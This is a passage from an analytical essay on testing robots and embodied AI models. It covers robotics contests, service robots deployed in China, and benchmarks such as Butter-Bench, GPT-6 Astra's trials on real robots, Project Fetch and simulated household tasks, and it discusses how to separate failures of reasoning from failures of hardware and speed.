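The organisers have also made the commands less predictable. In a harder version of the test, the RoboCup@Home (2018) rulebook gave each robot one normal, one incomplete and one erroneous command, in random order. A robot might have to fetch "a drink" without knowing which, or find that the object was not where the speaker had said. Under later rules for this version, the organisers hid at least eight problems in the arena, such as rubbish on the floor, misplaced objects and people who raised a hand when the robot came in. The robot had to find the problems itself, and it lost points for solving the same kind repeatedly,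 a rule that penalised specialisation more directly than any other in the contest's history.

According to RoboCup@Home's notes on the 2026 rules, the organisers dropped the harder version and cut the programme to four tasks, repeated every day, plus the restaurant task. Many teams previously had few runs because only some advanced to the later stages. Every team now does the same tasks several times, which makes the results more consistent.

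The organisers had good reason to want repeated tasks. In the contest's early years the tasks changed annually, and nobody could measure whether robots were improving. But a task that repeats daily gives a team several nights to repair its software for that task in that room. The organisers see improvement during the week as an advantage, but it is a drawback in a test of the robot's intelligence because some of the improvement is the programmers' work. The new rules increase reliability but make the test somewhat less resistant to preparation.

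Teams know the tasks months before they compete. Rügemer (2025), in *RoboCup@Home 2026 Rulebook*, announced the final rules on 2 December 2025, and the world contest in Incheon, South Korea, was due to open nearly seven months later, on 30 June (RoboCup@Home, 2026). A program generates the open commands, so teams cannot know the exact wording, but if they can run the same program beforehand, they can practise on thousands of very similar commands.

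The German Open of March 2026 gives a rough idea of the difference this makes. In the laundry task, which was new that year, the University of Bonn's robot opened a washing machine and took out the clothes. In the test of open commands, it understood all three commands, presented a plan for carrying them out, and partly executed two before time ran out. The robot understood more than it carried out, though the time limit makes this comparison loose. The result fits the team's design, in which a language model turns each spoken request into calls to prepared actions, and hand-designed programs carry those out. The robots can handle a new request as long as the actions it needs have already been prepared.

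### A coffee shop in a shopping centre

SciRoc, a European contest held in a shopping centre in Milton Keynes, England, in September 2019, set a task even closer to the café order. According to Robohub's *Day one at #ScirocChallenge* (2019), each robot had 15 minutes to do three things in sequence: report which tables needed serving or cleaning, serve one order, and greet a new customer and guide her to a table. Four teams entered, and a team from the University of Leeds won.

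The organisers let teams choose whether customers would order by speaking, showing a QR code or tapping an item on a screen. They made conversation optional because the task was mainly meant to test whether robots could perceive people and objects. CORDIS's *Robotic support in urban environments*, the European Union's summary, describes every task in the contest as similarly designed to test chosen functions and limit the effort that teams must put into the rest, for instance by letting them use ready-made parts.

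This is sensible engineering and makes a failure easier to locate, but it removes much of what would make the café task informative about general intelligence, because a tapped item is never ambiguous. One team, SocRob, wrote dialogue software anyway so that its robot could ask, "Sorry, did you ask for A or for B?" A judge who knew only the final scores could not have told whether a robot had resolved an ambiguous order or never received one.

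In another, less controlled SciRoc task, robots had to share a lift with volunteers who had no technical knowledge. The volunteers afterwards filled in a questionnaire about the robot's behaviour. Even in this task, the lift was a mock-up, for safety.

A later contest in the same shopping centre kept the coffee-order task and added others. BBC News' *Robots take over shopping centre in team challenge* reports that eight teams took part and that one from the University of Cambridge won the coffee task. A team could win a task while doing it badly, but the organisers counted the coffee task as one that at least one team had completed. No team completed the task of fetching household items for people with limited mobility.

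At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in China, the best robot in a household task put objects away, folded clothes and loaded a washing machine. Chi (2026) reports in *China's embodied intelligence is moving from stage to factory floor* that a robot of the same class failed to pick up a sausage in a restaurant task because the sausage was thinner than usual.

### Robots at work in China

A two-armed robot made by Galaxy General greets office workers in the morning at a FamilyMart convenience store in Beijing. Beijing Daily's *北京具身智能迈入全身协同新范式* (2026) describes it complimenting a woman on her dress, taking a bottle of water from a shelf and a sausage from an oven, and handing them to customers. So a machine can already greet, chat, fetch and serve in one place, at least in a familiar shop with familiar goods and customers close by.

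The company says the robot understands requests and decides for itself what to do. It also claims its robots in a battery factory run without remote control, but the newspaper reports no such figure for the shop. Zhang Zhizheng, a co-founder, acknowledged that a robot that does well in the laboratory often fails on site, so the developers have to collect new data and train it again. He claims the company's latest method replaces this with a few videos of a person doing the job, which anyone could film on a phone.

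If a robot can learn a new shop from a few videos, as claimed, that supports both sides. The robot would have some of the efficiency that Chollet calls intelligence, but it would also be easier to tailor to an announced test.

Other companies describe the same work at each new site. TMTPost interviewed three of them for *跑步上岗的具身智能* (2026). One, Zhidong Weilai, says every tourist attraction needs its own round of development. Its robots worked at three Canton Fairs, the trade fairs in Guangzhou, before it sent 16 to the autumn 2026 fair. It claims these 16 received 189,000 visitors in six days. That is nearly 2,000 per robot per day, or about one every 15 seconds over eight hours, so the figure has the same weakness as MINERVA's.

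In a Shenzhen restaurant, the company's robots take orders and carry dishes to tables. When a child runs in front of one, it stops, waits until the way is clear and carries on. Like RHINO, it can be safe around a child without understanding anything about children. The robots broke some plates at first, but the company says this has almost stopped after six months.

SMYZE, which runs automated drinks bars, went further and gave up the humanoid shape for a robotic arm because an arm is steadier and cheaper. It claims that only one drink in a thousand goes wrong. Pressing a stiff lid onto a soft cup can easily tip the cup and spill the drink, so the company added a separate device for lids. Hall hoped that a coffee test would be too awkward to solve with such devices, but adding one was the obvious solution for a business that only wants to sell drinks.

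Cheng Xiaoyu, an executive at SMYZE, told TMTPost about an acquaintance whose robot impressed a visiting manager and then kept breaking down. Because the manager often walked past, the owner put engineers on shifts to repair it. The owner saved the wages of three shop assistants but had to pay three engineers. The story is second-hand, and Cheng sells a competing product, but anyone who watched only the counter would have missed the repair work and judged the robot a success.

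A Chinese theme park raises the same problem on a larger scale. The robot maker AgiBot and the Chimelong Group opened the park on 24 September 2026 with more than 300 robots in about 100 spaces, according to Xinhua's *실제 현장에 투입된 후 로봇은 몇 개의 관문을 넘어야 할까* (2026). The robots perform, guide visitors, help with shopping and serve in a hotel. Xinhua names the rate of human intervention as an important measure, but gives no rate for the park. The range of services also doesn't show that any single robot can do more than one of them, because a different specialised machine could provide each service.

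### Robotaxis

In *A Turing Test For Self-Driving Cars*, Eden imagined a blindfolded taxi passenger who has to tell whether a person or a computer is driving, and who might also chat with the driver. A good driving system and a good voice assistant could together pass this test, though it seems to require one general driver. The driving system might have no information about the conversation, and the assistant might have none about the road except the destination and arrival time.

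A passenger could test how well the assistant and the driving system work together by making a request that needs both, such as "Pull in behind my sister's car, the one that's just turned left." The assistant has to pass on the description, the driving system has to find a car that fits it, and if two cars fit, one of the systems has to ask which is meant. The café customer who moves outside after ordering tests the robot in the same way, because it must connect what she said earlier with what it sees now. An ordinary ride to an address requires much less coordination between the two systems, even if the ride is long and the conversation is pleasant.

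### What has to change between trials

In all these cases, the robots did best where their makers had arranged something in advance. Each arrangement suggests a way to test whether the robot depends on it.

| Condition | What the makers could prepare | A change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A hand-drawn map of one museum | A café that the organisers choose that morning |
| Goods | A grip for the usual sausage | A thinner sausage, or juice in a carton |
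| Requests | Directions to a list of items | "Something for a sore throat" |
| People | A registration desk that follows a script | A customer who points, mumbles or changes her mind |
| Interruptions | Three phases in a fixed order | A second order during the first delivery |

Changing these conditions one at a time is less effective than it looks. If a test draws on 20 cafés, 200 products and 50 kinds of request, there are 200,000 possible trials. But a team that uses one program for the map, another to recognise products and a third to interpret requests has to prepare for only 270 things, and the programs will handle most combinations without further work. Only changes that affect each other defeat this approach. For example, if the carton of juice is behind the counter, the bottle is within reach and the customer has said she is in a hurry, the right choice depends on all three facts,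 so preparing for each one separately is not enough. Supporters' argument about combining abilities is strongest in cases like this.

The other remedy is to keep the changes secret, and the published contests are weakest on this point. Seven months' notice gives a generally intelligent robot some help, but it may give a narrow robot everything it needs to pass, because its makers can do the learning for it. An announcement also affects who enters. Teams that build a robot for a coffee task will enter the coffee contest, so the field will contain far more specialised machines that can pass than a random selection of robots would.

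Keeping the job itself secret would be too strict, since cafés train their waiters and Hall allowed his ten-year-old a week of practice. Practice is acceptable if the robot does the learning rather than its programmers. The organisers could collect the robots and forbid any change to their software before revealing the café and the menu. The robot would then get the same morning of instruction as a new waiter, from somebody who had never met its makers. Half of the trials could follow the published description, and half could depart from it in ways that people handle easily. A robot that scored 90% on the first half and 40% on the second would owe much of its success to preparation, which would be a much less plausible explanation for a score of 85% on both.

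A robot that passes a test in a restaurant could still be unable to do anything but wait on tables. To show that it can do more, the test's organisers would have to send the same robot, with the same software, to a pharmacy or a lost-property office the next day.

Nobody in the industry seems to think that robots are ready to serve the public. According to Chi, Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, told a conference in August 2026 that the turning point will come when a robot can do about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places from simple instructions. He expects that to take at least two or three years. Even then, a robot that failed every task in the other 20% of places would complete only about 64% of tasks overall.

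Specialised machines can serve the public in familiar places, and some can take an order in an unfamiliar restaurant. None of these trials shows a machine passing the whole café order with an unannounced menu and a customer who has left her seat. There is good evidence that a narrow machine could pass the tests organisers have run so far, but it is still a prediction that one could pass harder tests.

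## Whether a failure shows weak reasoning, a poor body or slow thinking

Suppose the café customer who went outside never gets her orange juice. The planner may be at fault, because it had the robot leave the bottle at her chair even though the camera showed the chair was empty. Or the planner may have sent the robot after her, but the controller could not steer it through the doorway. The sensors may have failed because sunlight behind the chair washed out the camera image. The interface, meaning the commands and information that pass between the planner and the rest of the robot, may have had no command for speaking to anyone else in the room. Or the planner may have taken ten minutes to work out where she was, and by then she had gone home.

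An examiner who counts only deliveries gives the robot a zero in all five cases, although only the first is plainly a failure of reasoning. Whether slow thinking counts against intelligence depends on the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, include speed among the ten abilities in theirs.

A robot's success rate alone doesn't show whether its failures come from weak reasoning, a poor body or slow thinking. Let r be the chance that the planner's decisions are good enough for the job, and b the chance that everything else works. If the two are independent, the robot succeeds with probability s = r × b. A robot that delivers 20% of its orders might have r = 25% and b = 80%, or r = 80% and b = 25%.

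A person can do the planner's job, using the same camera images and commands. If the person succeeds in a share s_h of the runs, then b must be at least s_h, because the person's own mistakes can only lower the score, so r is at most s / s_h. For example, if a person delivers 90% of orders through a robot that delivers 20% by itself, the planner's decisions are good enough at most 22% of the time. This assumes that the images and commands are at least as useful to the planner as to the person, which may not be true.

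### People and models at the same controls

Sharrock and colleagues designed Butter-Bench around this comparison. Their small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot 4, carries a camera, a laser scanner and a tray. The planner can move the robot, take photographs, send messages, read replies, wait, check the battery and park the robot on its charger. While the robot moves, the planner gets a new picture every second.

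In five separate tasks, the robot must notice that a user is absent, wait for a confirmed pick-up, find packages near the exit, identify the one containing butter from a label about keeping the contents cold, and reach the kitchen in moves of no more than four metres each. A sixth task covers the whole job, giving the robot 15 minutes to go to the kitchen, collect the butter, deliver it and return to its charger.

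Each model attempted each task five times, always starting from the same position and with no memory of earlier tasks. Three people then did the same tasks through a web page that gave them the same tools. They did not know the tasks or the layout of the building beforehand. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini ER 1.5 | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Llama 4 Maverick | People |
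|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Identify the butter | 0 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 40 | 100 |
| Notice the absent user | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait for confirmation | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 67 |
| Plan a long route | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Whole job | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| **Average** | **37** | **40** | **27** | **30** | **23** | **7** | **95** |

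The people's scores show that neither the robot's body nor its camera explains the models' failures. The robot could reach the right places, and its camera showed enough for a person to see that a desk was empty. Slow thinking does not explain the failures either, because the models' successful runs took less time than the people's. Sharrock and colleagues attribute the models' shorter times to the interface, which they had designed to be easy for language models.

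On waiting for confirmation, the models averaged 10% and the people 67%, which means that the models' decisions were good enough at most about 15% of the time. Sharrock and colleagues give the people's score on such tasks as 50% in their list of limitations, which would raise that limit to 20%. They acknowledge that their messaging setup was difficult even for people. The case where the user is absent is clearer, because the models failed all 30 runs and the people failed none.

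Even so, part of the gap may come from the instructions. Sharrock and colleagues told the models that the office was very busy and that they should ask questions only when a task required it. Two of the tasks reward a robot for contacting the user, so a model that took this instruction too seriously would do badly at both. Gemini ER 1.5, a version of Gemini trained for robots, instead asked so many questions that it failed three of its five attempts at the whole job. Its special training brought no overall benefit, since the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher.

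The scoring also counts some reasonable behaviour as failure. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly picked out the paper bag as the likely answer but turned the robot to get a better view, overshot, lost sight of the packages and drove back to base without answering. GPT-5 moved a little closer, looked and named the bag. It was reasonable for Claude to seek more evidence, and its mistake was in handling the robot. Another failure came from neither poor reasoning nor poor handling of the robot. When somebody told Gemini 2.5 Pro to "pass the butter", a line from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, it recognised the reference and quoted the cartoon robot's reply instead of doing the job.

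Nobody appears to have published Butter-Bench scores for newer models, so the table covers models from 2025. Anthropic and Andon Labs have since built another hardware test, Drone-Bench, but its task is to find and follow a target with a flying drone, not to serve people.

### Why the steps do not predict the whole job

Butter-Bench scores both the steps of a job and the whole job, so it seems to allow a check on whether combining the steps is itself difficult. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the whole job in 40% of runs, although it scored zero on one of the five steps and multiplying its step scores therefore predicts that it would never succeed. Grok 4 scored zero on three steps and also reached 40%. People also did better than predicted, scoring 100% on the whole job when the product of their step scores was 67%.

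Differences in the rules explain most of this. The four-metre limit applied only to the route-planning task, so in the whole job a model could send the robot to the kitchen with one command. Sharrock and colleagues describe the whole job as a combination of the other five tasks, but their criteria for passing it do not require the robot to notice an absent user or compare packages. The rule about waiting also seems to have been looser in the whole job, where the robot had to ask for the pick-up and then return to its charger. In the separate task, it had to wait or promise to wait.

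Identical rules would still not make the simple product correct. The chance of completing three steps in a row is

P(1, 2 and 3) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2)

When experimenters test the second step of a task separately, they normally start it from a tidy position they have arranged, but in a real job it starts wherever the first step ended. A café robot might pick up a bottle but hold it by the cap, which makes handing it over awkward. For a fair comparison, experimenters would have to start each separate test from positions in which earlier runs of the first step had finished.

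### GPT-6 Astra on eight robots

In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) connected a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra, to eight real robots: three single arms, a pair of arms, a two-armed robot with human-like hands, two wheeled robots with arms, and a legged humanoid. They gave the model no demonstrations, but they did give it written information such as joint limits and camera positions, and on some robots advice about how to grasp an object. Most trials had a time limit of about an hour. A person stood by with an emergency stop and judged the result by what had physically happened, regardless of what the model reported.

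In these trials, a researcher gave the robot an instruction, such as to stack blocks or fold a towel. The robot never took an order or handed anything to a customer, so the trials did not test customer service. The task closest to dealing with a person was to find someone standing at a door.

Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials but failed all 11 attempts to put a plug in a socket. Cai and colleagues describe different problems on each of the three arms used for the plug task. On one arm, Astra made the planning mistake of gripping the plug without checking whether that grip would let it go in. On another, the first failed attempt usually hit the socket and triggered a safety stop, so Astra had no chance to correct itself. On the third, the cameras had a poor view of the pins and the arm was close to its joint limits. Two of the three attempts there ended when the arm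 reported a collision. The score of 0 out of 11 therefore reflects hardware limits and poor visibility as well as weak planning.

Astra succeeded in 9 of 23 navigation and search trials, with tasks such as passing a blue chair on the left and finding a vacuum cleaner. It sometimes lost its heading or forgot that it had already arrived, and it spent so long checking that it was on the correct side of the chair that it lost its way. But this robot was much worse equipped than the one in Butter-Bench, with one uncalibrated camera, no map and no way to detect collisions. It estimated its position only from the speeds it had been told to drive at.

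Nobody tested how well people could control this robot using the same camera and commands. If people would have succeeded in 90% of the trials, Astra's decisions were good enough at most about 43% of the time. If people would have succeeded in only 45%, that limit rises to 87%, and the equipment could have caused most of the failures. Testing three people for one afternoon might have settled the question.

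In another task, putting an artificial flower in a vase, success appears to have depended on the position of a camera. The robot with one arm held the stem from above, so its wrist camera had no view of the mouth of the vase, and the flower ended up beside the vase. On the robot with two arms, the camera on the arm holding the flower had the same problem, but Astra moved the free arm until its camera had a view into the vase, and then put the flower in.

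The robot with the extra arm succeeded, which suggests that a poor body partly explains the failure. Reasoning also seems to have mattered, because the second camera helped only when Astra pointed it at the vase. Cai and colleagues note that demonstrations rarely include such a move, because a person steering a robot usually watches the scene directly. The comparison is only suggestive, since it rests on very few attempts with two different robots.

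Astra failed all three attempts to grasp a toy with the human-like hands when it wrote the grasping code itself, and succeeded in all three when it used a human-written script. In a system that comes with a controller, this failure would be the controller's fault. But Astra had to write part of the controller, so the failure also shows that it did not understand the hands well enough.

Some failures were purely mechanical. Both attempts to collect flowers in a basket ended when the robot's torso overheated. In another task, the robot pressed the right button on a washing machine but the wash did not start, and Cai and colleagues blame the machine. They counted the attempt as a success because they were judging the button press, although someone who needed clothes washed would have counted it as a failure.

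A successful trial can hide faults in a robot's movements. The humanoid picked up a soft toy and dropped it back on the table in two trials. In one of them, it made 26 arm movements, and every one stopped short of its target or ran out of time. Astra noticed the errors and adjusted. In the trial that failed, the toy fell off the table, and the humanoid could not get it back because the researchers had locked its waist and legs.

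When controlling the humanoid, Astra spent about 90% of each run thinking, typically 25 seconds per request. The two successful toy trials lasted about 75 and 88 minutes. Without any thinking time, they would still have lasted between six and ten minutes, so faster computers would help a lot but would leave the robot too slow for work such as waiting on tables.

### A robot dog and a beach ball

It is hard to tell from the toy and flower trials what a more capable planner could have done with the same robot. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) gives a better idea, because people controlled the robot first. In August 2025, eight Anthropic employees who knew little about robots tried to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. Anthropic randomly split them into two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. Both teams first used the manufacturer's controller, then wrote their own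 program to steer the robot from a laptop, and finally tried to make it find and fetch the ball by itself.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball autonomously, though the team with Claude came close.

The teams differed most in how well they connected to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed some incorrect information online, rejected the easiest method and still had no connection by lunchtime, so the organisers gave them a hint. If the trial had ended there, the team would have scored zero at fetching without any test of whether its members could plan how to fetch a ball. A machine that has to set up its own robot can fail at the same point. The team with Claude had a problem with perception instead.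 It had trained its software to recognise green balls, but at first the robot could not pick out its green ball on artificial grass.

When Anthropic ran that experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 could not connect to the robot without human help. In the follow-up by Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), also called *Project Fetch*, Claude Opus 4.7 did the programming alone, though a researcher plugged in the laptop, gave the first instruction and approved its commands. It took less than ten minutes in total, averaged over three trials, to complete the four programming tasks that both human teams had completed. The team with Claude had needed 181 minutes and the other team 361.

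Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and knocked it towards the starting point, but with too little control. The cause is unusually clear in this case, because people had tried the same robot in several ways:

| Who controlled the robot | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with a handheld controller | Brought the ball back | The robot's legs were good enough |
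| Staff writing a program for fetching | Failed | The programming was hard for beginners |
| A researcher with more robotics experience, writing a program | Brought the ball back | The sensors and software connection were good enough |
| Claude Opus 4.7, writing a program | Failed | Its program was probably at fault |

The table shows that the fault was in Claude's program, but this is poor evidence that Claude lacks general intelligence, because intelligent adults failed at the same stage. Ilie and colleagues also think current Claude models could very likely succeed with more time and additional software.

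### One model, several sets of controls

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) kept the language models the same and changed how they controlled a robot. It tested twelve models, mostly on simulated robots, with a few runs on a real robot dog. Depending on the trial, a model set the forces or movements directly, wrote a control program, trained a new controller by trial and error, or supervised a ready-made one.

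The models had to guide a robotic arm through simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. When they chose every movement of the hand themselves, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks. All the models did much better when a ready-made controller proposed each movement and they could accept, change or replace it. They had mostly lacked fine control, but an examiner who saw only the first result might conclude that they did not know how to put a plate on a stove.

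The ready-made controller did even better when no language model supervised it. Claude Mythos Preview, the best model at controlling the arm directly, overruled the controller too often on these familiar tasks. But on three new tasks that the controller could not do at all, Mythos Preview completed a significant share. A tendency to overrule the controller can therefore lower a model's score on familiar tasks and raise it on unfamiliar ones.

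Berman and colleagues also tried giving the models extra information. Mythos Preview's success on ten of the kitchen tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it had a cursor that reported which object lay at a chosen point and how far away it was. A compass reading helped every model they tested on walking tasks. Images that showed distance by colour made little difference. They conclude that the models mainly needed better orientation rather than a different view of the scene.

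Another of their experiments tested whether the models could read images well enough. They replaced the pictures with a written description of the scene from another model. Older Claude models did better with the description, which suggests that their weak point was getting precise information from pictures. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse with it, so they had been getting useful details from the images that the description left out.

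An aid can also cause new mistakes. On the real robot dog, Claude Opus 4.6 had a cross drawn at the centre of its camera view to help it steer. It saw a small rubbish bin to the left of the cross, decided it was out of the way and walked into it. The robot caught its leg on the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres. Without the cross, the model might have steered less accurately down the corridor and avoided the bin. In a separate trial, Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table it was looking for reflected in a glass door and charged towards the door until somebody stopped the robot. The camera was working properly and the model had found the right object in the image, but it did not realise that it was looking at a reflection.

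More recent studies have compared models using identical controls. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) gives four models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the same instructions and commands, so differences in their scores are not due to better equipment, though they may still reflect how well the commands suit each model. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) compares nine models on six tasks with real robotic arms. The models could do a variety of things with the arms but were not precise or efficient enough to finish the tasks within a practical number of actions. However, performance on those tasks doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026, so any estimate of how much the model is responsible for failures will soon be out of date.

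### What each remedy removes

Using a simpler body can make a robot's failure easier to explain, but it also removes part of the task. In Butter-Bench, somebody puts the butter on the robot's tray, so the robot never has to lift an object and the planner never has to plan how to hold one. The plug trials suggest that planning the grip matters, because the way Astra picked up the plug could rule out the next step. A planner that did perfectly on a robot without arms might still plan badly for one with hands.

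A machine can be compared with a person who does the whole job through the same controls, but this sets a lower standard than a person working normally. An ordinary waiter can glance sideways, hear somebody call from behind and feel a bottle begin to slip. A person who sees the café through one camera and chooses from a list of commands loses most of these advantages, so a robot could match that person and still be a much worse waiter than the same person working in the café. If the controls are so awkward that people also fail, the comparison shows almost nothing about the machine's reasoning.

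This remedy would be practical for the café order, since staff at the Tokyo café DAWN already work this way. The operators should get the same instructions as the machine, including any request not to bother people with questions. They should also have had about as much practice with the robot as the machine has. Experienced operators know the robot's quirks, so comparing them with a machine on its first day would make the machine's reasoning look worse than it is.

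Experimenters can also replace one part at a time, for example by running the same planner with two controllers. This works well if each part contributes separately to the result, but often they don't. In a set of simulated tasks, Cai and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded about 16% of the time by itself. Adding a trained controller whose proposals it could correct brought this to about 26% at best, and adding notes that Astra had made from demonstrations brought it to about 30%. With both, it reached 54%. The separate gains add up to 24 points, but together the two additions were worth 39, so about 15 points belong to neither of them alone. (The set-ups also differed slightly in how many movements Astra checked at a time.)

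The controller would have seemed to be worth 10 points if added first and 24 if added after the notes. One reasonable convention is to average the two and credit the controller with 17 points, but this only divides the shared gain evenly and does not explain where that gain came from.

Replacing parts also requires a robot whose parts can be replaced separately. Some systems use a single trained network to turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements, so they have no separate planner to replace. An experimenter can still change the camera or the arm, but cannot test the reasoning on its own. A test that accepted only robots with replaceable parts would exclude some designs for the examiner's convenience, contrary to Rohrer's criterion that the score should not depend on the builders' methods.

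An experimenter can measure the effect of slow thinking by scoring each task with and without a time limit. If a robot completes 80% of its orders when it has an hour for each, but 10% when it has five minutes, its main problem is speed. Berman and colleagues paused their simulated walking robots whenever the model was thinking. Controlling such a robot directly takes about 83 commands a second, and current models manage one every few seconds at best, so without the pause the robots would all have fallen over before the models could show any skill.

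Giving the models more time to think did not help much in most of those experiments, and sometimes made their performance worse. A time limit that only shortened their thinking might therefore do less harm than expected. With a real robot, though, a time limit also reduces how many times the robot can retry after a mistake, and several of Astra's successes depended on second attempts.

Without the limit, the test no longer measures whether the robot responds before the customer loses patience. In the café, she may finish her conversation, order from somebody else or leave while the robot is thinking, and noticing this in time is part of the job. Cai and colleagues want future tests to use a *world clock*, a rule that the environment keeps changing while the machine thinks. In their simulated kitchen, GPT-6 Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner under an egg, but the egg had charred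 by the time it did so. In a simulation, though not in a real café, the same trial could be run once with the clock stopped and once with it running, and the difference would show how much of the failure was due to delay.

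## Whether simulated places and customers can replace real ones

In a simulator, an experimenter can pause time, reset the room after every mistake and have the same customer leave her chair at the same second in a thousand trials, none of which is possible in a real café. Researchers therefore test many planners in simulated buildings, and some also replace the customer with a simulated user, a program (usually a language model) that acts as the customer. These are separate decisions, since real people can give orders to a robot in a simulated building. They also introduce different errors, since a simulated bottle may be easier to grip than a real one and a simulated customer may be too patient.

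### How a simulated test runs

*EMBODIEDEVAL* (Cheng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 tasks in 125 simulated scenes, including homes, shops, offices and gyms. In each episode, the model starts at a point in one scene and receives a written task, a picture of what is in front of it and a list of possible actions. It can move to a neighbouring point on a fixed network of positions, interact with an object or a person, or choose an answer to a question. After each action, the simulator updates the scene and returns a new picture, with a note on whether the action worked. The episode ends when the model completes the task, answers wrongly or has used 24 steps. Experts needed about 11 steps on average.

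The simulator decides whether a task is complete by checking *predicates*, statements about the scene that are either true or false, such as "the juice is on the table by the window". The check is exact and free, which is a large part of the appeal.

People who had never seen the tasks completed 97% of them using the same pictures and actions as the models. The best of 19 models, GPT-4o, completed 25%, and random choices completed 5%. The people passed all 34 social tasks, which include delivering items and interpreting gestures, while GPT-4o passed four. The people's scores show that the simulator's pictures and controls do not explain the models' failures. Newer models would probably do much better.

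Success is harder to interpret. To hand something over in this simulator, a model has to be holding the object, be next to a person and choose "hand over". These conditions don't require the person to take the object.

*Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the ideas of the Tong test, which came from the same group, in a simulated home. It uses eight activities from early childhood, including building with blocks, setting a table and packing for a trip. In one task, the model controls a virtual girl who has three minutes to tidy a dining table for three people. At each step, the model gets three pictures side by side and a text list of the names, colours and positions of objects in the scene. It then calls a ready-made function, such as one that makes the girl walk to a named cup and pick it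 up.

Even with this help, the best of 17 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged only 24.5 out of 100. GPT-5 averaged 21.5, with 69 for choosing gifts and 3 for working out what buttons do. Because the list of objects reduces how much the model has to perceive, poor perception probably doesn't explain the low scores, though the functions may have been awkward to use. The top five models in the ranking on the group's website, BIGAI's *General Testing*, are all from 2025, and there is no human score for comparison.

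Simulation also lets software generate new tasks with little effort, which makes it harder for teams to prepare for a particular one. *Automatic Cognitive Task Generation for In-Situ Evaluation of Embodied Agents* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that explores an unfamiliar simulated scene and makes up tasks from what it finds there. It produced 87,876 tasks from ten scenes. As with RoboCup@Home's generated commands, teams could still practise on tasks of the same kind. On these tasks, BIGAI lists scores of 74.7 for people and 67.7 for the best model, OpenAI's o3. The gap is much smaller than in Cheng and colleagues' results, but many of the tasks are short, such as counting objects or saying whether a table is in view, so they do not show how a model would manage a whole job.

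### Astra with demonstrations and extra steps

Scores in simulation did not stay low. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Cai and colleagues report results on 12 simulated benchmarks as well as the trials on real robots. Before the test, they let GPT-6 Astra study recordings of successful runs, where these existed, and write itself notes, reference movements and small programs. On most of the benchmarks, they also let it take up to ten times the official number of steps.

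Astra then succeeded in more than 95% of episodes on several sets of tabletop and humanoid tasks, and in about 90% when following directions through buildings. On RoboDojo, where robot arms do precise jobs such as hanging mugs on pegs, the extra steps roughly tripled Astra's success rate, to 81.9%. Astra did worst at long household jobs and at long routes with several destinations, and the extra steps made little difference on those routes.

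Giving Astra demonstrations is fair when comparing it with ordinary robot programs, which train on the same recordings. But the demonstrations make its scores less informative about general intelligence because, as Chollet argued, skill can come from practice. They account for only part of Astra's success, though. On four tasks for a simulated humanoid, it succeeded in 70.8% of episodes without demonstrations and 90.8% with them. The notes helped less when the test tasks differed from the recorded ones.

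The extra steps let Astra notice a failed grasp and try again, but retrying works only if the mistake is reversible. When Astra tipped over a cup in one episode, the liquid stayed on the simulated table and no further steps could put it back. On a real robot, retries also wear out motors and take time.

The simulator helps Astra most by pausing while it computes. RoboDojo's official step limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, while Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing. Suppose a café robot needed 76 seconds of movement and 55 minutes of computing to deliver a juice. The delivery would take more than 56 minutes in a real café. A paused simulator would record it as taking 76 seconds, with the customer still in her seat, and would give the same score to a robot that needed only one second of computing.

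### Making breakfast before somebody leaves

Cai and colleagues propose three principles for future benchmarks: tasks should come from people's needs, the machine should get no demonstrations of them, and time in the test environment should keep passing while the machine thinks.

Benchmark designers mostly choose tasks that a robot can already perform, because somebody has to record the demonstrations. They also tend to define success by a fixed goal. In one task about cooking bacon, an attempt counts as a success once the bacon passes a set temperature, even if the bacon has burned or the stove is still on.

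Cai and colleagues' alternative begins with a request that somebody might actually make, "Could you make me breakfast?", from a resident who has to leave in 15 minutes. Toast alone is worth 0.5, an egg with toast 0.8, and an egg with toast and coffee 1. The breakfast keeps its full value for 15 minutes and then loses value steadily until it is worth nothing at 30. If the judge multiplies the two numbers, a breakfast worth *u* that arrives after *t* minutes, with *t* between 15 and 30, scores

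u × (30 − t) / 15

A full breakfast that arrives after 20 minutes scores 0.67, while an egg and toast served on time score 0.8. The full breakfast must arrive within 18 minutes to match that score. The robot therefore has to decide how ambitious a meal to attempt. If the goal were fixed, its author would already have made that decision.

The judge also enforces rules that are not in the request. The robot must shut the refrigerator within a minute of opening it, turn off an empty burner within two minutes and dry a wet floor within five. The judge has access to the temperature at the centre of the egg, but the robot does not.

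The robot gets no demonstrations, but it may still learn by exploring the home and experimenting with the appliances. The test counts the time this takes and any damage. An examiner could then measure how quickly the robot becomes competent in a new place, which is close to what Chollet wanted.

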